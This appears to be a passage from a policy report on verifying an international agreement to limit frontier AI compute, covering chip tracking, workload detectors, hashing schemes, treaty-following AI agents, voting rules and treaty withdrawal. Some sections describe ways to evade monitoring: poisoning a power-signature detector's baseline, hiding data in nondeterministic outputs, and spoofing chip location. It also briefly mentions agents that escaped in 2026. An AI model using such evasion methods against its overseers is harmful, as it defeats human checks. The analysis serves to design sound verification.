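| Guarded exits | Fences, cameras and joint checks on what leaves | Chips leaving the site | Guards collude, or nobody watches the recordings | High, under 2 years |
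| Limits on data between groups of chips | Special network equipment and cameras | Connections fast enough for a large training run | New training methods need less data | High, under 1 year |
| Re-running part of the declared work | Detailed records and a data centre both sides trust | False records of past work | Secrets leak, or the results don't match exactly | Medium, 1–5 years |
| Controls in or beside the chip | A secure processor in a tamper-proof case | Forbidden work as it runs | Someone breaks in or hides a backdoor | Medium, 2–5 years |
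| Intelligence gathering | Satellite images, financial records, human sources | Undeclared sites and projects | Small sites look like ordinary industry | High, under 1 year |
| Interviews | Access to staff, with guarantees of their safety | Broken promises of many kinds | Staff lie or don't know | High, under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes | Safe reporting channels and offers of asylum | Broken promises of many kinds | Nobody dares to come forward | High, under 1 year |

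### Keeping track of chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. When they wrote, fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register each new chip at the factory. Chips already in use would be harder to trace, because there were probably a few million, with no central record that Scher and Thiergart knew of.

A secret data centre is difficult to find because it can be small. A site with 5,000 Nvidia H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. If developers can train one model across many locations, 20 such sites could replace a data centre with 100,000 chips. Splitting the work this way might make training more expensive, but a government determined to cheat could afford it.

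Most researchers include inspectors in their plans. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals, of which seven included on-site inspectors and only four included verification mechanisms on the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes inspections as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously.

Cameras could cover the time between inspection visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspections as relatively established and says they are intrusive mainly during setup. It suggests that enforcing export controls would be a good way to test such methods before an international agreement depended on them.

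Chips could also report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal and use the time it took to reply to calculate the farthest away it could be. Scher and Thiergart thought this would take two to four years to introduce. The method gives only an approximate location, and a government that extracted the chip's secret key could make another chip answer in its place.

### Watching what the chips do

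Inspectors who know where a chip is still don't know what it is doing. Scher and Thiergart found that one of the most promising approaches for the near future is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to keep exchanging large updates to its weights, whereas a group of perhaps 128 chips can answer users' questions while exchanging little more than text with the outside world. A data centre could therefore have fast connections within each group and slow ones between groups.

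Inspectors could check compliance with limits on data transfer by looking at the network equipment, without reading any code. But the limits might block legitimate uses that need to transfer more data, such as working with video, and developers could get around them with better methods of training across distant sites.

Another approach is to recognise training from a chip's electricity use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded its current during permitted work. Software then flagged any current that differed from those recordings. It detected all 188 periods of hidden training in the main test, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of training, and in one study the detection rate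 fell to 43% when training was disguised in a way the detector had not seen.

This result is encouraging, but the test used a single chip and a small model, and nobody adjusted the disguises to beat the detector. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 50,000 chips would also produce about 5,700 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before investigating.

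Kimpson also found a more serious weakness. An operator could secretly train a model while inspectors recorded the permitted work, and the detector would then treat training as normal. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level completely hid one disguised run. The detector still flagged ordinary training, so inspectors could not have exposed the problem by running a known example. They would need to be certain what the chips were doing during the recording, which probably means reading the operator's code.

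Governments could fit each chip with a secure processor that checks the chip's work or blocks unapproved jobs. The two would sit in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could develop a version for existing chips in one to two years, and that producing and fitting it would take another year. Each government would have to believe that the other had not hidden a backdoor in the processor.

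### Spies, staff and satellites

Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal things that no sensor would pick up, such as a manager's order to hide an incident. Both methods have been used before and need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart propose offering asylum to people who report violations and giving them communication channels that can withstand heavy state surveillance.

These methods would probably work better in the United States than in China. An American engineer can already talk to journalists or members of Congress, while a Chinese engineer would take a much greater personal risk. An agreement that relied heavily on whistleblowers might therefore expose more American violations than Chinese ones, even if both countries cheated equally.

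Intelligence agencies can check compliance without the other side's permission. Satellite images can show a large building project, though they probably won't show whether it is an AI data centre or another kind of data centre. Agencies can also follow purchases of chips and cooling equipment, or notice that well-known researchers have stopped working on public projects. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it learned of a violation, so its government could be sure that another country had cheated but unable to prove it.

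Intelligence is also one of the few ways to discover that weights have been stolen. Inspectors can do more before a theft, by checking that a model's weights stay in a small number of guarded sites. Scher and Thiergart note that a site secure enough to prevent chip theft may still be far less secure than weights require.

### Checking without learning secrets

An inspector who reads a company's code can see whether it is training a forbidden model, but can also learn the company's most valuable methods. One low-tech solution is to require inspectors to live at the site and to restrict their contact with home. Scher and Thiergart argue that if AI keeps advancing quickly, the secrets inspectors take home may be out of date within months or a couple of years.

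*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using software to review code for compliance while protecting privacy. It warns that a developer could disguise its work to fool the software, much as people trick chatbots into ignoring their safeguards.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a system that would check a data centre's work without showing it to the inspector. It relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Any change to the data almost certainly changes the hash, but nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the data. The system would work like this:

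1. Devices on every cable into or out of the data centre compute hashes of the traffic. The inspector receives only the hashes.
2. The operator keeps the original data.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility repeats the work and tells the inspector whether it matches what the operator declared.

The inspector can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks have a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of finding at least one false record. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, however much data passes through the site. The operator can also see everything the inspector receives, because the cable carrying the hashes splits the light and sends a copy to each side.

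Nobody has built this system yet, although Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The system would check what enters and leaves a data centre, so a secret training run could still take place inside. It is meant to stop the operator from getting the results out, which would also require guards to prevent anyone from carrying them out on a disk. AI computations also don't always produce exactly the same result twice, so an operator trying to cheat could hide some information in the differences.

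The secure facility is a bigger problem because it would handle some of the most sensitive data in both countries, and any company in its chip supply chain might have added a hidden weakness. Scher and Thiergart thought that building a data centre both sides trusted could take years of joint work.

Hashes could also help with evaluations. A chip would compute a hash of a model's weights and code during the test and again when the company runs the model for customers. If the hashes match, the company is running the model that was tested. Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode that could support this, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that it was secure against a government with physical access to the chip.

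### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building compliance into the AI agents that governments use. An agent would follow its government's instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. For example, if the treaty banned cyberattacks on power grids, the agent would refuse to carry one out. The proposal is meant to let governments promise restraint without having outsiders monitor every instruction they give.

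The agent would have to recognise a violation even when its orders were misleading or split into harmless-looking steps. The government that owns it could also retrain it or use a different agent. Other countries would therefore have to check which agents a government was running and how it had trained them, which brings back much of the problem the proposal is meant to solve.

Scher and Thiergart considered a similar idea and estimated that it would take between 1 and 100 years, with a question mark after the 100. They thought current models were too easy to manipulate, but that the idea might be cheap enough to be worth trying anyway.

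There is also the legal question of who is responsible if an agent violates the treaty despite its training. *Treaty-Following AI* argues against making agents legal persons and proposes treating their actions as those of the state that deployed them. It would do this by updating how lawyers interpret the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which set out when a state is responsible for someone else's conduct.

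Treaties also contain vague terms, and two governments could train their agents to interpret the same term differently. One option in the proposal is for agents to apply the Vienna Convention's general rules of interpretation. Another is to write special rules into each treaty and create a body to settle disputes, but an agent may have to decide in seconds, before any such body could rule.

The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, although the agents that escaped in 2026 belonged to companies. It could add some protection against misuse by governments, but it would not replace inspections.

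### If a tenth of the chips disappeared

Suppose a country has registered 50,000 H100s in one data centre and secretly moves 5,000 of them to a warehouse. At half their peak speed, those chips could perform 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 46 days.

If 10% of the chips on a country's register were missing, inspectors could find out by looking for a random sample instead of counting every chip. If they looked for k chips, the chance of finding at least one missing would be 1 − 0.9ᵏ. A sample of 44 gives a 99% chance, as long as the country cannot forge the identities of replacements.

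The timing of the visits matters more. If inspectors came every three months on a known date, the country could move the chips the day after a visit, finish the training run and return the chips before the next visit. If inspectors came unannounced at random times, once a month on average, the chance of no visit during the 46 days would be about 22%.

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long mechanisms would take to build but not how quickly they would detect a violation. The delays below are rough estimates for this example and assume each mechanism is already working.

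| Mechanism | Would it notice? | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Register alone | No, until someone compares it with the site | None possible |
| Cameras and guarded exits | Very likely, since 5,000 chips fill about 625 servers | The same day, or a few days if staff review recordings later |
| Sensors on each chip | Yes, when the chips go silent | Minutes, then days or weeks to rule out repairs |
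| Location signals | Yes, if the chips go offline or move far enough | Hours to a day |
| Power records | Probably, unless other equipment makes up the difference | Days to weeks |
| Random inspections | Yes, with a 99% chance at each visit | About a month on average |
| Re-running declared work | Only if the country invents work for the missing chips | Weeks to months |
| Satellites | Probably not, because the warehouse is too small | Months, if ever |
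| Interviews and whistleblowers | Only if someone who knows talks | Weeks to years, if ever |

An alarm would show that the chips had gone, but not where. To demand a visit, inspectors would need a suspected address and approval under the agreement's voting rules. This delay would make cheating more attractive, because the country could keep the new model even if it returned every chip.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored chips. If inspectors found a warehouse with 5,000 unmonitored chips, a strict limit like this would make the violation easier to prove, because nobody would have to show what the chips had been doing.

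Cameras and random visits would probably be enough to catch this kind of cheating, and neither needs a technical breakthrough. It would be much harder to catch a country that had never registered the 5,000 chips. Inspectors would not find them missing from the data centre and cameras would not record their removal, so other governments would have to rely on factory sales records, intelligence agencies or informants.

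## Voting rules and the updating of standards

Suppose an informant gives inspectors the address of a warehouse full of unregistered chips. Whether the inspectors can visit it depends on who votes on the request and how many votes it needs. Similar rules determine whether the parties can lower an outdated compute threshold.

### The main rules

| Rule | When a decision passes | What it protects | What it can block |
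|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Nobody objects | Each party's right to refuse | Anything that one party dislikes |
| Simple majority | More than half the votes are in favour | The group's ability to act | Proposals without majority support |
| Qualified majority | A larger share, such as two thirds, is in favour | Large minorities | Proposals that a large minority opposes |
| Double majority | It wins two separate counts, such as among rich and among poor countries | Each group from the other | Proposals that either group rejects |
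| Weighted votes | Enough votes are in favour, and some parties have more than others | Those who pay most or have most at stake | Proposals the largest holders oppose, if the quota is high |
| Veto | A particular party does not object | That party | Anything it opposes, however many others want it |

Treaties often combine these rules. Under Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol, parties that want tighter limits on an ozone-destroying chemical must first try for consensus. If that fails, they need two thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limit binds even the parties that voted against it. In 1990, the parties agreed to replace the original 1987 rule, which required the two thirds to represent at least half of all consumption of the chemicals and so gave the heaviest users more power.

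A double majority might reassure developing countries about an AI agreement. Renata Dwan, who worked on the UN's Global Digital Compact, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that some of them had suspected talk of AI safety was a way to deny them access to the technology. Under the Montreal rule, developing countries as a group could reject standards that denied them access. But the rule gives no single country a veto. The United States and China are in different groups, and each could be outvoted in its own, so both would probably want more protection before accepting the rule for AI.

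### One objection in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. Its November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, showed how much one government can do under that rule.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, but after a week of talks the conference agreed on 21 November only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* notes that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

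Russia did most of the blocking. On the first day, it objected to letting observers such as the EU and civil-society groups take part, which forced much of the week's discussion behind closed doors, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, a copy of an AFP report. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal by Friday's deadline. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) also attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to Russia.

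Other governments had doubts too. A diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations, but Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. The United States was reluctant to accept a binding treaty. Diplomats said its delegates looked for a statement everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of The Guardian's reporting. But in September, American and Russian delegations had removed a draft's requirement that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine.

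Because decisions required consensus, governments with doubts could let Russia object for them, so it is hard to know how many would have voted against negotiations. At the convention's previous review conference, in 2021, more of them objected openly. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for preventing negotiations that time.

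According to Antena 3, more than 100 states wanted new law in 2026. If at least 86 of them were parties to the convention, a two-thirds majority rule would have allowed them to start negotiations. But a vote could not have made Russia ratify the resulting treaty.

Supporters could also negotiate elsewhere. Human Rights Watch points out that governments negotiated bans on antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions through independent processes. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. Similar absences would be a greater problem for frontier AI, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers.

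### What a share of the votes is worth

If consensus gives each government too much power to block decisions, an agreement could use weighted votes. Their effect is harder to predict than it looks. Suppose party A has 40 votes, B has 30, and C and D have 15 each, and a decision needs a quota of 60 votes. Six coalitions can reach the quota: A and B; A, B and C; A, B and D; A, C and D; B, C and D; and all four together.

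A party is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. A and B are each decisive in four of the six winning coalitions, so A's ten extra votes give it no more power than B. C and D are each decisive in two. No party has a veto, because any three parties together have at least 60 votes.

Small changes in the quota matter a lot:

| Quota | Coalitions in which A, B, C and D are decisive | Who has a veto |
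|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4, 4, 2, 2 | Nobody |
| 61 | 5, 3, 1, 1 | A |
| 75 | 3, 3, 1, 1 | A and B |

Raising the threshold from 60 votes to 61 gives A a veto, because B, C and D have exactly 60 between them. At a threshold of 75, B also has a veto. C and D can also block a decision if they vote together, because A and B have only 70 votes.

These counts treat every coalition as equally likely, which would be unrealistic if A and B were rivals like the United States and China. If A and B never voted together, only two coalitions could reach 60, and both would need C and D, so the two smallest parties would be the most powerful. With a threshold of 75, nothing would pass. Negotiators should therefore check a voting rule against the alliances they expect.

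How votes are weighted matters as much as the share of votes needed to pass a proposal. If votes were proportional to computing capacity, the United States would have about 75% of them and China about 15%. The United States could then pass any proposal by itself under a two-thirds rule, so China would have no reason to accept that system.

### Intelsat's two voting systems

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that some researchers see as a model for a joint AI project, used weighted votes from the start. The 1964 agreement and its list of shares, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the American member 61 of the 100 votes. Most decisions needed a simple majority of the votes cast, so the American member could pass them alone.

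Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite system, needed the votes of the largest member, the United States, plus at least 12.5 votes from other members. The other members had only 39 votes between them, so they could never outvote the Americans.

The European members together had 30.5 votes, and Australia, Canada and Japan together had the remaining 8.5. The United States therefore needed some European support on these fourteen matters. But if a deadlock over certain matters, such as budgets or launches, lasted 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5 extra votes, so it could overrule all of Europe with the support of Australia, Canada and Japan. Britain had the second-largest share, but its 8.4 votes were just too few to let the United States proceed with British support alone.

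The agreement also protected the American majority as Intelsat grew. Later members could hold no more than 17% of the original shares in total, and everyone else's share shrank in proportion. Even if newcomers took the full 17%, the Americans would still have 50.6%.

Governments agreed on a permanent replacement in 1971. It took effect in 1973 and was much less favourable to the United States. According to the text published by JAXA, Japan's space agency, no member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. If the board could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision could pass in either of two ways:

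- at least four board members with two thirds of the votes supported it;
- all but three board members supported it, however many votes they had.

An Intelsat member with 40% of the vote could block the first route alone but needed three allies to block the second, so the largest member could neither pass nor block a substantive decision by itself. These rules might work for an AI board, although the United States accepted them only after controlling Intelsat for seven years.

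*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, recommends the satellite precedent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do essentially all economically useful work. Forethought's follow-up, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would give the United States 52% of the votes, because Forethought thinks the project would otherwise be politically unrealistic. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the nine founding countries. The United States could block any decision. Any four of the other eight founders could also block a major decision, although all eight together would own only 15% of the project. The United States could decide most other matters without their support.

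### Voting on an inspection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has no weighted votes. At first, only the United States and China would sit on its Executive Council. Both would have to agree to any action, and either could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. Together they could amend the treaty for every other party. The other parties could recommend changes but not vote on them, even if the changes created new duties for them.

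The council would also have to approve any challenge inspection, a visit to a site where one party suspects another of cheating. Approval requires consensus, so either China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own warehouse. This is a serious flaw in a treaty meant for governments that do not trust each other.

The proposal models these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. But that treaty lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the country that requested the inspection nor the country under suspicion may vote. The test ban treaty requires 30 of the 51 council members to approve an inspection, and the council must decide within 96 hours.

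| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty | Proposed superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 | 2 at first |
| What happens without a decision | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection | No inspection |
| Fewest members that can stop it | 31 | 22 | 1 |

An abstention therefore favors inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention and works against it under the test ban treaty. An evenly split council would let a chemical inspection go ahead but block a nuclear one. The difference matters because many governments would rather abstain than anger a powerful country. But a rule that makes inspections easy to approve does not guarantee that states will request them. No state asked for a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years.

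The rule for chemical weapons would not work for a council of two, since nobody would be left to vote when one member accused the other. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia avoided this problem by letting each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year without a vote. The superintelligence proposal already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. If it gave each government a right to some of those inspections, neither could veto the inspection of a suspicious site. The two governments would then need strict limits on what inspectors could see, because each could use its inspections to look for trade secrets.

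### How fast the rules can change

The superintelligence proposal argues that requiring consensus would protect the treaty from short-term pressure to relax its limits. Consensus would help prevent a formal change, but a fixed compute threshold gets weaker as algorithms improve, even if its text stays the same. A government that wanted a looser limit could therefore get one by refusing to agree to an update.

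Their proposal partly deals with this by letting the head of the technical body change thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would last 30 days, after which either government could end it. A month might be long enough to deal with a dangerous release. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5, suspended it and restored access within 22 days. But a month is too short for a problem with a training run that takes several months.

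Ordinary amendments are much slower. The *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (ITSO, 2026) describes a change that the members of ITSO, Intelsat's successor body, approved by more than two thirds in March 2007. What appears to be the same amendment took effect in January 2017 (ITSO, 2025).

Governments had similar trouble updating ship safety rules. Under a 1960 convention, two thirds of the parties had to accept an amendment before it took effect, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances. The Safety of Life at Sea Convention of 1974 therefore introduced tacit acceptance for most technical rules. An amendment takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. A country that objects is not bound by the amendment. After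 the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to adopt a security code for ships and ports in December 2002, and the code took effect in July 2004.

The table compares delays between the adoption of a change and its entry into force. The last column shows how many times too high a new compute threshold would be by the time it took effect, assuming that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. This is the illustrative rate from the discussion of thresholds.

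| Change | Delay | Times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change in the superintelligence proposal | None | 1 |
| Tighter limit under the Montreal Protocol | Normally 6 months from formal notice | 1.4 |
| Ship and port security code | 19 months | 3 |
| Intelsat's successor body | Nearly 10 years | About 900 |

Actual delays would be longer because these figures leave out the time governments need to negotiate a change. Even the ship-safety procedure looks slow for AI, although negotiators could shorten the period for objections or set future thresholds in advance.

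Under the ship-safety rules, countries with half the world's shipping tonnage can block an amendment. If an AI agreement used computing capacity instead of tonnage, the United States could block every amendment alone. Without that rule, an amendment could take effect despite a United States objection, but it would not bind the United States. Opting out is less attractive in shipping because foreign ports can turn away ships that don't meet the standards. An AI agreement would need a similar penalty, such as closing members' markets to models that had not passed the latest tests.

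### What to leave to experts

Technical experts could update standards faster than governments could. They could replace a test whose answers had leaked, or lower a threshold after a new training method appeared, without waiting for dozens of parliaments to approve the change. One government would also find it harder to block an update, provided that the experts voted by majority and no government could veto the result.

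Experts can make political decisions without meaning to. Lowering a compute threshold may bring a country's only AI company under expensive security rules, and that country's government may reasonably want a say in the decision. The experts may also depend on the large developers for information and jobs. Tacit acceptance only partly addresses these concerns, because a small country may not have enough specialists to study every amendment and object in time.

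Updates by an AI treaty's experts would also probably not be enforceable in American courts, so Congress would have to pass a law telling an American regulator to adopt them. In 2006, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, a US appeals court ruled that decisions the Montreal Protocol's parties made after ratification were not law that American courts could enforce. It said that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions about giving lawmaking power to an international body.

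The Montreal Protocol offers a sensible compromise. Parties can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the result binds all parties, but adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI agreement could let experts choose test questions and adjust existing thresholds within a range written into the treaty. New duties, such as registering chips, would still need each state's consent.

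For instance, the treaty could allow experts to lower a compute threshold to as little as a tenth of its original level. At the rate assumed in the table of delays, this range would last about three years and four months, after which governments would have to negotiate a new one. By then they would have had time to see how the experts used their power, but a government that disliked the results could refuse to renew that power.

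## Duration, withdrawal and termination

A government that loses a vote on new thresholds can accept the result or leave the treaty. An AI agreement therefore needs rules on how long it lasts and how a party may leave. It also needs a way to relax its limits if AI development becomes safe enough.

### When a treaty has no exit clause

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has default rules for treaties that don't specify their own terms on duration, withdrawal or termination. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Under Article 54, as covered by LegaCarta, a party can leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that a party may not leave unless it shows that the negotiators meant to allow exit or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The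 party must then give at least 12 months' notice.

A state can also try to leave because circumstances have changed fundamentally. Under Article 62, it has to show that the parties did not foresee the change, that the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms their remaining duties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that this could apply if a country outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That case would be hard to win, because negotiators of an AI treaty will almost certainly have discussed outsiders catching up, so a party could not easily call it unforeseen. Courts are also reluctant to accept such claims. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use this rule to escape a treaty on building dams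 on the Danube.

The procedure is also slow. The state has to notify the other parties and, except in urgent cases, wait at least three months for objections. If a party objects, the parties have 12 months to settle the dispute before either side can start formal conciliation.

Under Article 60, if one party to a two-country treaty violates an essential rule, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In a larger treaty, one party may suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes the position of every party. A secret training run would probably qualify under a treaty that limits training, but a party suspending its duties would need convincing evidence of the run.

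Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can normally withdraw only from the whole treaty, so a government couldn't reject inspections and keep its right to buy chips. Protocols are separate treaties, however, so when negotiators choose what to put in each one, they also decide what a government can leave separately.

### Fixed terms, notice periods and "extraordinary events"

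Most treaties have their own rules on duration and withdrawal. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, studied a random sample of 234 agreements and found withdrawal clauses in 70%. Escape clauses, which let a party set aside some duties without leaving, appeared in 19%. Only 13 agreements had neither kind of clause and no end date.

Exit clauses create a "lawful, public mechanism" for leaving a treaty, in the words of the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, quoted in Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005). A state can usually leave without anyone's approval, but it may have to give notice, wait some years before doing so, or state a reason.

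| Treaty | How long it lasts | How a party may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years' notice, which ends the treaty for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first, unlimited since 1995 | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
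| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Unlimited | 90 days' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, plus up to five more | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year's notice, but not in the first three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months' notice, citing extraordinary events; a state at war stays bound until the war ends |

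Finke's survey gives six months' notice for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X of the treaty requires three.

In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos finds these periods "strikingly meaningful and systematic". Helfer (2019) reports in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* that treaties whose members would be tempted to cheat tend to have longer notice periods. Treaties meant to stop governments from reversing their own policies tend to have longer waiting periods before a member can give notice. An AI agreement would have both problems, since a government could be tempted to cheat and its successor could want to leave.

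A fixed term sets a date for the parties to reconsider a treaty, but the renewal rule determines how easily they can extend it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let a majority of its parties decide on an extension after 25 years, and in 1995 they made the treaty permanent. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed an extension of no more than five years. The two governments agreed to extend it in 2021, days before it would have ended. It expired in February 2026 without a replacement, although neither government had withdrawn.

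An "extraordinary events" clause lets a party leave if it decides that events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Each state judges this for itself, so the clause does little to stop a government that is determined to leave, but it does make that government explain its decision, which may help the other parties decide how to respond. Under an AI agreement, a government could cite a rival's new model, a theft of model weights or an algorithmic breakthrough, and at least one of these will probably happen in most years.

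### How exits have gone

| State and treaty | Notice or announcement | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | Notice on 29 December 1934 | 31 December 1936 |
| United States, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Notice on 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | Announced on 10 January 2003 | The next day, according to North Korea |
| United States, Paris Agreement (first exit) | Announced on 1 June 2017, notice on 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
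| Russia, New START (suspension only) | Announced on 21 February 2023 | 28 February 2023 |
| United States, Paris Agreement (second exit) | Notice on 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal a day before the three-month notice period ended. In 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Finke notes that many parties still don't recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. An AI treaty could avoid a dispute over how much notice remains by stating that a party that cancels its notice must restart the full notice period if it later decides to withdraw.

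As of mid-2026, Finke knew of no other state that had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But in June 2025, during Israeli attacks on Iran, the Iranian foreign ministry said that parliament was preparing a bill to leave.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited existing and future American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so it resembles a limit on AI more closely than most arms treaties do. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty, arguing that it prevented the country from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue states". He did not accuse Russia of breaking it. Russia responded by abandoning START II, another nuclear arms treaty, the day after the American withdrawal took effect. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could also fail because of concerns about outsiders.

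Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty banning antipersonnel landmines after giving six months' notice in 2025. They cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined the treaty.

The Paris Agreement shows that a waiting period can delay withdrawal considerably, but only until it expires. Huikuri (2023) describes how the rules kept the United States from leaving soon after President Trump's announcement in 2017. The exit took 41 months, and his successor rejoined about 15 weeks later. When Trump returned to office in 2025, the three-year bar had expired, so leaving took only about a year. Helfer points out that any state that leaves the UN climate convention automatically leaves the Paris Agreement. The convention's own waiting period had ended in the 1990s, so the first exit could also have been faster. A framework convention on AI would need to prevent states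 from leaving its protocols early in the same way.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, alleging American violations, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons. The treaty had no clause for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Suspension let Russia stop inspections and data exchanges without giving the three months' notice required for withdrawal. An AI agreement should specify when a party may suspend its duties and require that party to keep admitting inspectors during the suspension.

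Japan followed the Washington Naval Treaty's exit rule exactly when it withdrew. It wanted a navy as large as those of Britain and the United States, but the treaty allowed it only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of them. The two-year notice period gave other navies time to prepare, but it also gave Japan time to design the *Yamato*, a battleship far above the treaty's size limit, which it began building in 1937.

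### The argument over easy exit

An easy exit makes it less risky to join. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance each year that it will come to regret an AI agreement. The chance of regret would be about 41% within five years and about 65% within ten. A government that could never leave might reasonably refuse to sign. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) calls an exit clause a form of insurance against other members leaving or outside circumstances changing. It adds that long notice periods can also attract members, because they reduce the risk that another member will leave suddenly to gain an advantage.

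However, a promise that a government can easily abandon is worth less to the others. If China could leave an AI agreement in a month, the United States would be less willing to close a training project or reveal where its chips are. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) uses an economic model to show that the possibility of exit reduces the best level of initial cooperation. In the model, that level is always below full cooperation, but never so low that nobody would want to leave. Governments that insist on an agreement nobody would want to leave might have to accept one that requires almost nothing.

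States also have reasons besides the law to stay in an agreement. The political scientist Averell Schmidt used data on all treaties registered with the UN and found that after a state leaves a treaty, its former partners ratify fewer agreements with it. For a small country, this damage could outweigh the benefits of leaving an AI agreement. It would probably deter the United States and China less, because they have more to gain from racing ahead and other countries would find it harder to avoid dealing with them.

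*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that many organisations can survive the loss of an average member. An AI agreement could survive Norway's departure, but not that of the United States or China. It would make sense to require more notice from countries with frontier developers than from others, though they would probably object.

### When the parties should relax a limit

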